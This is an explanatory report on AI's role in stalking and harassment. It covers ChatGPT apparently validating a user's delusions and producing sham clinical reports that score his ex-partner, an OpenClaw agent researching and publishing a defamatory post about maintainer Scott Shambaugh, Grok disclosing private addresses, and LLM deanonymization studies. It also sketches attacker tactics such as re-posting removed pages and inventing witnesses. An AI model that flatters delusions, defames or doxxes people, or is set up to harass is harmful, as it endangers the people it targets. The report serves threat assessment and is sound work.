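Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old podcaster from a Pittsburgh suburb, has been sentenced for harassing 11 women in several states. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats, according to *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, 2026). He was romantically interested in many of the women. Between May and November 2025, he turned up uninvited at their homes and workplaces, followed them, and posted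 their pictures, names and locations. He talked about breaking their jaws and fingers. Two of the women obtained protection orders, which he violated online and in person. When gyms banned him and people reported him to the police in one city, he moved on to another.

In October 2026 a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison and called his behaviour "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable" (WPXI, *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online*, 2026).

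The chatbot's part in this is much less certain. Prosecutors wrote in the indictment that Dadig relied on a chatbot's advice while he was stalking the women. Everything known about that advice comes from Dadig's own claims about ChatGPT, which may be unreliable because he had a podcast to promote. His plea establishes that he stalked and threatened the women, but not what ChatGPT's replies contained or whether he would have behaved differently without them. He did the travelling, following and posting himself, so if the chatbot contributed anything, it was encouragement or ideas.

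### Jane Doe v. OpenAI

Another case has far more detail about the chatbot, though nearly all of it comes from one side. A San Francisco woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on 9 April 2026. Her lawyers, Edelson PC, set out her allegations in the *Complaint* (2026). She had not yet seen her ex-boyfriend's conversations with ChatGPT, so she relied on documents he had sent her, his descriptions of the chats, and emails to OpenAI on which he had copied her.

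Doe alleges that the man, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, became convinced after months of heavy ChatGPT use that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. When nobody in medicine took him seriously, GPT-4o's replies allegedly attributed this to powerful forces and treated helicopters near his home as surveillance. In July 2025 Doe urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional. He wrote back that nobody he knew was qualified to judge him, and that ChatGPT now scored him as "a level 10 in sanity".

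He also used ChatGPT to interpret their breakup. According to Doe, it generated dozens of reports about her styled as clinical assessments. One described her attempts to get him help as "weaponized concern". Another scored her 26% across twelve dimensions, including truthfulness. A third gave him 96% for integrity and again gave her 26%. Some reports used an invented citation style that alluded to the American Psychological Association. Doe says he sent a scored analysis to her family, friends, business associates and managers, and to his own family.

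She later told OpenAI that her score had been 31.2 out of 120, which is also 26%. The matching scores don't confirm each other, because both came from the same man's account through the same model, but a colleague who received two of these reports might think they did.

On 28 August 2025 OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it classified as "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company upheld the ban the same day. The next day it restored the account, apologised and said the deactivation had been a mistake. He then complained that his paid subscription was still missing, and included a link to one of the reports, which had Doe's full name in the title. OpenAI's Trust and Safety Team replied with advice about logging in to the correct account. Doe argues that the apology strengthened the man's belief that he was right and everyone else was wrong.

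On 13 November she wrote to OpenAI herself. She identified him as her ex-boyfriend and stalker, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban. OpenAI replied the next day, calling her message "extremely serious and troubling" and saying the company was reviewing it. She alleges that she heard nothing more.

His messages became more threatening in the following weeks. On 31 December he left a voicemail about whether she would walk away with her legs intact, and used ChatGPT to encode a menacing message about her in Base64, which represents data as plain text. He sent the encoded message to her and her relatives and told them to have an AI decode it. On 6 January 2026 he texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Doe's lawyers write that ChatGPT encouraged his death threats, but the help they describe in detail is the Base64 encoding, which is not encouragement.

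Police arrested him later that month, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On 8 April the court ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him there from jail.

The August flag may have been wrong, though Doe's lawyers treat the arrest as proof that it was correct. They quote two alarming chat titles, "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation", from a screenshot the man sent Doe in September. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), suggests that the second title probably refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women suffocates the fetus. The complaint's list of his files supports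 this, since one title mentions "400 Million In-Utero Asphyxiations Per Night". Material like that could conceivably have set off an automated check for mass-casualty weapons. If so, the flag was wrong about weapons but still identified a man who was frightening a woman, and a reviewer who checked only for weapons would not have noticed her.

With his release imminent, Doe sought an emergency order requiring OpenAI to cut off his access and make sure he had not opened new accounts (*Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO*, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), Judge Harold Kahn ruled on 13 April that the account must stay locked until a hearing on 6 May and that OpenAI must give her lawyers copies of the chat logs by 17 April. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of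 the situation. That is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November, unless "the situation" means his release. No published account of the court's 6 May decision appears to exist, so for now only the people involved know what is in the logs, which could confirm or undermine her story.

### Does the chatbot cause the fixation?

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits describe chatbots as a cause of delusions about other people. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a suit in which ChatGPT allegedly fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive, then helped her plan his murder. Lawyers suing a company have an obvious reason to blame its chatbot. In such cases, the chatbot might have created the fixation, accelerated one that had already begun, or merely been where a fixated person wrote down their thoughts.

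The last possibility deserves more attention than it gets. People have long had delusions about the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues mention a classic 1919 paper on patients who believed that a machine was influencing them, in some cases through invisible wires attached to the bed. Nobody thinks a machine caused those delusions. So many people use chatbots that some users will be fixated on somebody by coincidence. Suppose a country has ten million chatbot users, and one in 10,000 of them would become fixated on another person this year even without chatbots. That makes 1,000 fixated users, many of whom would discuss the target with a chatbot, and a journalist could find ten of them even if chatbots had no effect.

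However, unlike a diary, a chatbot sometimes adds accusations or other ideas that the user did not raise. Micky Small, a writer interviewed by CBS News, recalls that ChatGPT introduced a soulmate named Aven, who had supposedly shared thousands of years with her. When she questioned whether Aven was real, ChatGPT replied, "This person exists. In a body." None of the other cases comes closer to a chatbot creating an attachment from nothing, although Small already believed in past lives.

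Clinicians and researchers disagree less about this than the lawsuits might suggest. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Stevie Chancellor, one of Moore's co-authors, says she thinks AI can start a downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. In the same article, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin reports that the cases his team analysed showed clear delusional beliefs but no hallucinations or disordered thinking, which would have suggested a chronic illness such as schizophrenia. This is weak evidence that chatbots are making people ill who would otherwise have stayed well, because people had delusions without other psychotic symptoms long before chatbots. Many of the intimacy seekers in *Study of Stalkers*, for example, were convinced that their target loved them.

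In his July 2025 email, Doe's ex-boyfriend complained that ChatGPT "used to tell me I was metabolically broken", even after he had uploaded what he regarded as clinical proof. He wrote that it changed after "thousands of hours" of input, though he may have been exaggerating, since a thousand hours is 125 eight-hour days. If his account is right, he held the belief while the chatbot's replies still contradicted it, and he persisted until they stopped. That suggests ChatGPT strengthened at least this part of his belief rather than creating it. "It did what no person did: it listened," he added. The email shows less about his fixation on Doe, who had ended the relationship before he asked ChatGPT to explain it.

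Acceleration seems the most plausible reading of these cases, but nobody has shown it for a single stalker. Researchers would need chat logs that begin before the fixation, and evidence from outside the chats of when the person's behaviour changed. Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. This may be because affection keeps people talking, or because people who are going to talk for hours are more likely to become affectionate.

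The July email also matters for judging whether newer models are safer. About 81% of the chats in Moore's study were with GPT-4o, an older model, and 11.8% were with its successor, GPT-5. The researchers still found sycophancy and delusional content with GPT-5, but had too little data to say whether it was better or worse. In a response to the Doe lawsuit quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, OpenAI said it has continued to strengthen ChatGPT's replies "in sensitive moments" with help from clinicians. That may well be true, but a tester who typed in the sleep apnoea theory once, early on, might have received a sensible contradiction and passed the model. Testing for the problem he describes requires someone to keep arguing for weeks.

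Chatbots do sometimes discourage people. In Moore's logs, users who expressed suicidal thoughts received discouragement or a pointer to outside help 56.4% of the time, far more often than users with violent thoughts received any discouragement. Automated monitoring can also work against a stalker. In *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, Colton (2026) reports on Darren Zhou of Palm Beach County, Florida, who was flagged and pleaded guilty, apparently without the reinstatement and apology that Doe describes.

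A chatbot can also make a fixated person more dangerous without changing his beliefs. Futurism's *Partner In Crime* describes how Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, would supply accurate home addresses for private individuals, often with phone numbers and relatives' addresses that the user had not asked for. In her November message to OpenAI, Doe complained that the authoritative-looking documents validated her ex-boyfriend's delusions, and separately that ChatGPT let him produce far more of them than he could have written himself. Proving the first complaint would require his full chat history and probably a psychiatrist, but the second doesn't depend on what he believed, because her managers received a scored report on her character either way.

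## How an agent carries on a reputational attack

Doe's ex-boyfriend had ChatGPT write reports about her, but he had to ask for each one, choose who should see it and send it himself. An AI agent can do those jobs too. Someone who wants to ruin a person's reputation has to research them, build an accusation, publish it, get it to people who matter to the target, and repost it if it is removed. Each step used to take enough time or nerve to put some people off. In February 2026 an agent completed most of these steps against the software developer Scott Shambaugh in well under a day.

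### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Maintainers review changes that outsiders propose, and AI tools were producing so many poor ones that matplotlib's maintainers had begun to require a human who could show that they understood the change. Shambaugh (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and that he closed the request as a matter of routine. The account belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers.

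The agent then published a 1,100-word blog post about him. It used his record of code contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy. It called his decision prejudice and attributed it to fear that AI would make him worthless ("It's insecurity, plain and simple"). The agent had also searched the wider internet for personal information about him, and it presented invented details as fact. In a second post, it listed lessons from the episode, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

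The post left out why Shambaugh had closed the request. He had written up the task himself and set it aside for newcomers to learn from, though writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have turned it down whoever had written it.

Using instructions from another developer, Shambaugh compiled a record of the account's activity on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work. The agent had acted at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The post about him appeared eight hours in. Afterwards the agent kept proposing changes to other projects and blogging about its experiences.

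Shambaugh appealed for the agent's operator to come forward, and the operator eventually did, anonymously. The operator said they had supervised the agent only lightly and run it on models from several providers, so no single AI company could see everything it did. The agent ran for six more days after the post appeared.

### Who decided to attack him

Shambaugh thought from the start that probably nobody had told the agent to write the post. He later considered the activity record good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but still thought it unclear whether the operator had directed the post. The record makes it very unlikely that a person was pretending to be software, since nobody works at regular intervals for 59 hours without sleeping. But it can't show whether the operator typed one sentence in the seventh hour telling the agent to hit back. The agent would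 have run all night with or without that instruction, so the record is about equally likely under either explanation. Daniel Feenberg, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt.

Shambaugh worked out how the agent could have written the post without being ordered to. An OpenClaw agent takes its personality from a text file called a soul document, which the operator can edit and the agent can rewrite as it runs. The default text includes "have opinions" and "be resourceful before asking". If the operator adds that the agent is a scientific coding specialist who writes about its work, an indignant blog post is a fairly natural response from the model when someone rejects its code. This operator went further and told the agent not to stand down. The operator also forbade it to leak private information,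 but added, "Everything else is fair game."

One commenter on Shambaugh's blog thought it far more likely that the operator wanted to punish a developer for not appreciating the program. The commenter pointed out that such an operator wouldn't have needed to ask for a hit piece, only for an emotional response arguing against discrimination. That is a good objection to Shambaugh's remark that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write something like this through their websites, because a model might well agree to the politer request.

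The agent's own output doesn't settle whether its operator ordered the attack. In a later comment, the agent claimed that it had deployed itself and that its operator had told it, after the incident, to stop wasting tokens (the units of text that operators pay for) on arguments with maintainers. Shambaugh was right to give the comment little weight, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its own history whether or not it is true. The operator's story is also hard to check, and operators have an obvious reason to play down their part. It seems most likely that the operator gave the agent a permissive setup and no specific order, but an order would have left almost the same evidence.

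The most important point for threat assessors is that possibly nobody was fixated on Shambaugh. The post is long and personal, with research into his past, a theory about his secret motives and a sense of injustice. To an assessor who assumed a person had written it, these features would suggest a grievance and a willingness to put hours of effort into it. A unit like FTAC would start looking for the writer's criminal record, family doctor and shotgun licence. In this case it might have found an operator who had never heard of Shambaugh before the post went up. Switching off the agent would then have been enough, and no treatment or protection order would have been needed.

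Because Shambaugh knew he was dealing with an agent, he took the post as "not indicative of an obsessive human who might wish me physical harm". He was probably right, but an operator isn't necessarily harmless just because software wrote the text. A resentful stalker could run the same program with one extra line in the soul document and blame the program afterwards. An assessor therefore has to learn something about the operator before lowering the level of concern, which is difficult when nothing ties the agent's account to a name.

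### Finding out about the target

Researching a stranger used to take many hours of searching or require paying a detective agency. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent to measure what this research costs now. The agent typically starts with only a full name and an employer or university. It searches public pages, filters out material about other people and combines the rest into a profile. Its profiles were more than 90% accurate, and each took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. At that rate, the man in the earlier example who pursues fifty people at once could have a profile of each of them for less than $150, using under eight and a half hours of computer time.

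The most dangerous item in such a file is a home address, because it makes an approach possible. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (Harrison Dupré, December 2025) reports a test of the free web version of Grok with the names of 33 private individuals. Ten searches immediately returned the person's current home address, seven returned an old home address, and four returned an accurate work address. In a dozen cases Grok gave details of somebody else, often with a similar name, which could send a stalker to the wrong person's home. Grok refused outright only once. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all declined comparably simple requests.

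Sherman's *Dear Chatbots* (2026) connected this result to data brokers, the companies that compile and sell personal records. An OECD incident database entry, *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), classed Grok's disclosures as harm that had already happened. Both relied on press reports, so they don't add independent evidence of how often Grok discloses personal data.

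The chatbots that declined in December have not reliably protected personal information since. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a journalist found ChatGPT would give out an outdated address and phone number. The article followed an MIT Technology Review report on continuing research by Yael Eiger and two collaborators. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) describes that research as a study of how people can use chatbots to find personal information. Harrison Dupré's *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (2026) reports that Meta AI, unasked, started prompting a woman to look into her own family after she shared a video of herself and her daughter singing. These are single incidents, so they don't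 show how often any of these chatbots discloses addresses today.

An agent can also start from an anonymous account and find the name of the person behind it. This matters to anyone who has written under a pseudonym about a person they are afraid of, such as a woman asking a forum how to leave her partner. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a summary of what each user had written. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues think a skilled investigator would have noticed the same clues, but might have needed hours.

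They also warn that these people were easier to find than most, since someone who links to LinkedIn isn't hiding. The agent named the wrong person for about 7% of the accounts, and they argue that this rate should carry over to real anonymous accounts. Suppose it does, but the agent correctly identifies only 7% of the people who really are hiding, instead of 67%. Then about half the names it produces would belong to people who had nothing to do with the account, and a stalker might go after any of them.

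In *AgentDoxx*, published in October 2026, Wen and Li report a harder test. They generated 822 artificial interviews, each based on public information about a real person who had once answered questions on Reddit, and removed names and other direct identifiers. The agents could run up to ten web searches per interview. The five best configurations named the right person 47% to 48% of the time. Two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's supervision, so a company's refusal policy cannot stop this kind of search altogether. Without any web search, three open-weight models named between 15% and 28% of the people.

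The agents' wrong answers were also easy to filter out. In six of the configurations with web search, only 18% to 45% of the proposed names were correct, but when Wen and Li kept only the answers that the model had marked as high confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. This may not hold for people who have left fewer traces online, since everyone in the test had posted an introduction on Reddit with a link to their own pages.

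Defences helped less than they appeared to. Wen and Li took a sample of interviews that the models had identified and masked the names of people, places and organisations in them. At least one model still found the right person in 85.3% of the sample. Instructions to protect privacy were more effective, and cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had already retrieved it. A developer who checks only the final answer would count those as successes, although the agent's records contain the name.

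The main limit on this stage is still how much information about the target is public. Shambaugh had already had his details removed from data brokers' lists and thought carefully about what he posted under his own name. The agent used what it found to argue that he was "better than this", which is unpleasant but much less dangerous than publishing his address.

### Writing and publishing the accusation

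To make a convincing accusation, a writer used to have to read through the target's past, pick out what looked bad and arrange it into a story. The agent's post about Shambaugh shows how much of this a model can now do unaided, because the agent built it partly from true, checkable facts about his contributions. Shambaugh called the post "well-crafted and emotionally compelling". It was also wrong about his reasons, which readers could find out by going back to the original discussion, but most readers of most accusations don't check the source.

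An agent saves much less effort on publishing, since anyone has been able to start a free blog for twenty years or more. But with an agent, no person has to publish the post. Someone who writes a furious post at midnight may reread it in the morning and worry about being sued or looking ridiculous. An agent's loop may include no such pause. The post goes up when the loop reaches that step, and an operator who supervises lightly may learn of it only later, if at all.

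The model may still refuse, but this is a weak obstacle for an operator who can switch models or reword the request. Hosting companies can take pages down. The threat of a defamation suit still deters people who have something to lose, but only if they expect the target to find out who they are.

### Getting it to people who matter

An accusation on a blog that nobody reads does little damage. Doe's ex-boyfriend knew her family and managers and could write to them directly. A stranger has to find out who such people are, and a person who writes to an employer about an employee's character tends to look unbalanced.

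This agent had an easier way to reach Shambaugh's fellow developers. As Willison (2026) noted, it replied to the closed request with a link to its post, so they could see the accusation where they discuss his work. Shambaugh himself brought much of the later attention by publishing his own account on 12 February. Press coverage followed, including PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. He had the skill and free time to draft a reply the same day, and he hoped that replying early would suppress the agent's version. But his reply also alerted a great many people to the accusation. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* says he came forward "at tremendous cost to his privacy".

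Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet sided with the agent. This is one person's impression, not a figure from a sample. Commenters also differ from people who only read, and some may already have believed that a project should judge code without asking who wrote it. His more useful observation is that readers tended to side with the agent more often when someone had linked directly to its blog than when they had come through his post or the full discussion. If he is right, the version people read first matters a good deal, and a target is better off quickly publishing a short, factual account that is easy to link to than posting a long rebuttal a week later.

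Limited attention also constrains mass defamation, the most frightening version of this threat. Shambaugh warns that one person with a hundred agents could defame thousands of people, and the writing and publishing would certainly be cheap enough. But thousands of posts on unknown blogs would compete for very few readers, and most would probably go unread. The posts to worry about would be those an agent sent to a particular employer, school or landlord, who would need to believe only one of them for it to do harm.

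### Coming back after removal

An agent with a timer and saved notes can check every hour whether a host has removed its accusation, and rerun the publishing step if so. A person has to notice the removal, open another account and upload everything again, and may lose interest each time. This comparison is inferred from how agents work, because the Shambaugh case doesn't show what happens when a host removes an agent's accusation.

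The closest real example is an agent that wrote articles for Wikipedia. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that after volunteer editors banned the agent from contributing, it wrote several blog posts complaining about them. The ban kept the agent from contributing to Wikipedia but didn't stop it from writing about the editors elsewhere.

Some invented numbers show why speed matters here. Suppose a host takes five days to remove a page and a human harasser takes ten days to put it back. The page is then up for 5 days out of every 15, or a third of the time. If an agent restores it within an hour, it is up more than 99% of the time. Should the host get its own response down to an hour as well, the page would still be visible half the time:

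share of time visible = time to remove / (time to remove + time to restore)

Removing pages faster helps a host only up to a point, and the host does better if it can also delay the agent's return each time. An agent needs an account, somewhere to publish and usually a paid connection to a model, and losing any of these can stop it for days if a person has to replace what was lost. The agent can also stop because its operator turns it off or forgets to pay.

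### How an accusation lasts

A page that stays up can do harm long after its author has moved on, because people look each other up. Shambaugh wondered what would happen if HR at his next job asked ChatGPT to review his application. A chatbot with web search builds its answer from the pages it finds. One hostile blog post is a small part of that material for someone with a large public record, but it may be nearly all of it for a private person. An employer could then read a calm, fluent summary in which an anonymous accusation looks like general knowledge. Asking three chatbots wouldn't corroborate the accusation if they all found the same page, because corroboration requires independent sources.

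Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research his situation, and their safety filters often ended the conversation. He interpreted this as self-regulation by the AI companies. Commenters on his blog suggested instead that people had filled the agent's pages with a string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue. His experiment therefore doesn't show much about what a chatbot would tell a future employer.

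Such errors can occur without an attack. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, the two chatbots gave out a Spanish engineer's private number as the contact for pharmacies and other businesses, and he received at least eight misdirected calls or messages in three months. Each customer had asked separately and had no reason to doubt the answer. A false accusation would be harder for the accused person to notice, since people who believe it don't usually call that person to check.

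Deleting the original post may not be enough either. Chen and colleagues found cases where AI search tools kept showing profiles of people, including phone numbers, after the source posts were gone. When they reported this to the platforms, only one indicated that it intended to address the problem.

News coverage can add errors of its own. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the attack on Shambaugh and included quotations from him that he had never said or written. His blog blocks AI tools from reading it, and Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had made up plausible quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations, and its senior AI reporter apologised. The invented remarks were mild and wouldn't have hurt him. But in its first notice the site said only that the story had not met its standards, which led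 some readers to conclude that the attack itself had been made up.

People have begun to sue over false AI statements about them. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had given a journalist the false information that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed it. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely placed him at the 2021 Capitol riot, and Meta settled that August. Both plaintiffs alleged that a model had made something up. When a harasser plants the accusation online, an AI company can argue that it only summarised a real web page. The target would then have to pursue whoever published the page, which in Shambaugh's case was an agent with an unknown owner.

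### How many cases there are

Very few cases of agents acting against people are public so far. Besides those of Shambaugh and the Wikipedia editors, there is one from August 2026 that isn't harassment but partly resembles it. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes how an agent reportedly removed someone from a gym's waiting list. The operator presumably had nothing against that person, who was just in the way. A Chinese police campaign that used AI tools against its critics belongs in another category because officials directed it.

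On 14 November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) asked on the social network Mastodon for examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and asked whether anyone was collecting them. He linked to one example, Shambaugh's, which was then nine months old. He expects both deliberate and unintended harassment by agents to become more common.

So few cases might mean that these attacks are rare, or that people rarely recognise them. Shambaugh knew what had attacked him because he had already identified the account as an agent and had been following OpenClaw. The Wikipedia editors had caught their agent before it started complaining about them. Someone whose employer receives forty complaints about them in a fortnight, all signed with ordinary names, would probably report a human stalker, and the police would probably record the case that way.

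## False witnesses, forged documents and mass complaints

An employer who receives forty complaints about one employee in a fortnight will probably conclude that the employee has done something wrong. That is usually sensible, because one accuser may have misheard something or hold a grudge, but forty separate people are unlikely to make the same mistake or tell the same lie. This reasoning works only if the complaints come from separate people, and an AI agent can write forty letters about as easily as one.

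### What five accounts are worth

Suppose five people write to a school accusing a teacher of humiliating pupils. Before the letters came, the head teacher would have put the chance of this at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that each account is three times as likely to arrive if the accusation is true as if it is false, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 3. If the five accounts are independent, the ratios multiply:

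1/99 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243/99

That is a probability of about 71%. If one person wrote all five letters, the head teacher really has only one account:

1/99 × 3 = 3/99

The probability is then about 3%.

Two accounts are independent if, once we know whether the accusation is true, receiving one doesn't change how likely we are to receive the other. Five honest parents who all heard the story from the same child therefore amount to one account. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem in teams of AI agents that vote on an answer, and describes discounting copied votes to get an "effective sample size". The head teacher needs to do the same with the five letters. If two are copies of a third, three accounts remain, the odds are 27/99 and the probability is 21%.

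Even 3% may be too high for the single author. A ratio of 3 suits an ordinary parent, who is more likely to complain if the teacher has done something wrong. Someone fixated on the teacher might write regardless of what the teacher had done. His letters would have a ratio close to 1, so the probability should stay at about 1% however many he sent.

### Do people notice a shared source?

In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil gave 240 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one optimistic and one pessimistic article. On a 100-point scale, the first group was 15 points more confident in the optimistic view than the third group, and the second group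 was 13 points more confident than the third. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant.

Inattention doesn't explain this, because the participants were good at picking out the names of the experts they had read about. In a later experiment, half the participants agreed beforehand that articles with separate sources are more believable. Even they showed no significant difference in confidence afterwards. But confidence was six points higher with separate sources, and each group had only about 40 people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

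The last experiment tested a claim that is closer to an accusation. Its articles reported that students had seen a bear at a school. Separate witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but a single witness cited in every article raised it by only 4. People apparently do discount repetition when the claim is about something a person either saw or didn't see. A harasser can avoid this by inventing four witnesses instead of quoting one four times. He can also accuse the target of something nobody can simply see, such as being manipulative or unfit for the job.

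Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues tested more repetitions in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, using up to ten mock social media posts about genetically modified crops. Confidence rose over the first few posts whether they cited one expert or several, then levelled off when the posts cited a single expert but kept rising when they cited different ones. So a fortieth "witness" with a new name might still add to readers' confidence, while a fortieth post linking to the same blog probably adds very little.

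AI systems that sort complaints may make similar mistakes. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports an experiment in which several agents read the same feed of evidence. The agents accepted a rumour more than half the time under majority voting, and adding an AI judge with access to the original material didn't bring the rate below half.

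### Can readers spot an invented person?

People mostly can't tell from the writing alone whether a complaint was fabricated with AI. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested 300 British adults on 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 written by ChatGPT. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, no better than chance, and the language models tested did no better. People were suspicious of glowing reviews but especially bad at recognising fake negative ones, which is discouraging because a fabricated complaint is more like a negative review than a positive one.

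*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) gives the same range, apparently from the same experiments, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. Training raised accuracy only to about 55% in another study, although people who write with language models every day did much better.

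Specialised detectors work well if they have enough text. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, trained theirs on messages in which models imitated real Reddit and Telegram users. They measured how often a detector scored an AI example higher than a human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On posts by real Twitter bots, the best score was about 0.72 for single messages and about 0.97 with 20 messages from each account. The researchers warn that those bots were older and easier to spot than today's. A school may also get only one letter from each supposed parent, although a letter is longer than a tweet, which helps.

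Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not show whether a complaint is honest, since honest people also use chatbots to write complaints. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman in the first half of 2026 were more than 50% above the same period of 2024. Reasons included AI drafting, housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights. A Labour caseworker quoted in *The Guardian* (Kommersant, 2026), a summary of that newspaper's reporting, estimated that AI had played some part in half the emails her office receives.

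If her estimate of 50% held for honest letters generally, and every fabricated letter were AI-written, a fabricated letter would be twice as likely as an honest one to show signs of AI (a likelihood ratio of 2). If one letter in 100 is fabricated, finding that AI wrote a particular letter would raise the chance that it is fabricated from 1% to about 2%. If an office rejected every AI-written letter, about 98% of the letters it rejected would be honest.

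### A police campaign against critics

The most detailed description of fabricated corroboration comes from a Chinese police campaign. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes the banning of a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. OpenAI then searched the internet for traces of the events described in those reports.

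The user described how operators had faked an obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, who was alive, and posted them in large numbers. In 2023, Voice of America's Chinese service had reported a rumour that he was dead. OpenAI also found an X account called the "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary that August.

Another target was Hui Bo, a critic with about 11,000 followers on X. According to the user, operators posted abuse under his tweets until he argued back, then filed thousands of reports against his replies. They also created dozens of accounts imitating his, so that people searching for him would find the wrong one. OpenAI saw that X had restricted Hui's account and that impostors were filling the search results, but it could not confirm that anyone had sent the reports or that they had caused the restriction. If the story is true, the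 tactic is especially nasty because moderators would have been reviewing replies Hui really wrote, under the false impression that thousands of people had taken offence.

These matches show that the events happened, but they are weaker evidence of who was responsible. An official writing up his unit's achievements might take credit for a rumour that someone else started. A hashtag attacking the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi is better evidence. The user's report from late October 2025 named it as the operation's own, and OpenAI found only a small number of posts using it, beginning at about that time, so an outsider would have had little reason to know about it.

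OpenAI could not confirm the most alarming claims. The user said they had attached AI-made "screenshots" to some false reports as evidence. They also quoted a security official as saying that operators had forged papers from a US county court and shown them to a social media platform to get it to remove content. The official admitted that they had not completed the attempt, but thought it had potential. Other prompts described how officers might make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. In one case, plain-clothes officers had supposedly put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photographs of them as if the posters were authentic.

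All of this comes from one person's account. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* takes the same claims from OpenAI, so it doesn't corroborate them.

The user claimed that 300 operators were working on such campaigns in their province. In another update, they reported that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or less than 0.3%, drew over 300 shares or comments. Officials tend to exaggerate their successes, so this poor result is one of the more believable figures in the case.

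### How much could one person do?

One person with a few AI agents could now do most of the writing. A language model can easily produce fifty thousand short posts, the invented biographies, the insults meant to provoke a reply and the complaints about that reply. Forging simple documents doesn't require the resources of a police force either. The same February publication describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who posed as lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce attorney registration records and a New York State Bar Association membership card.

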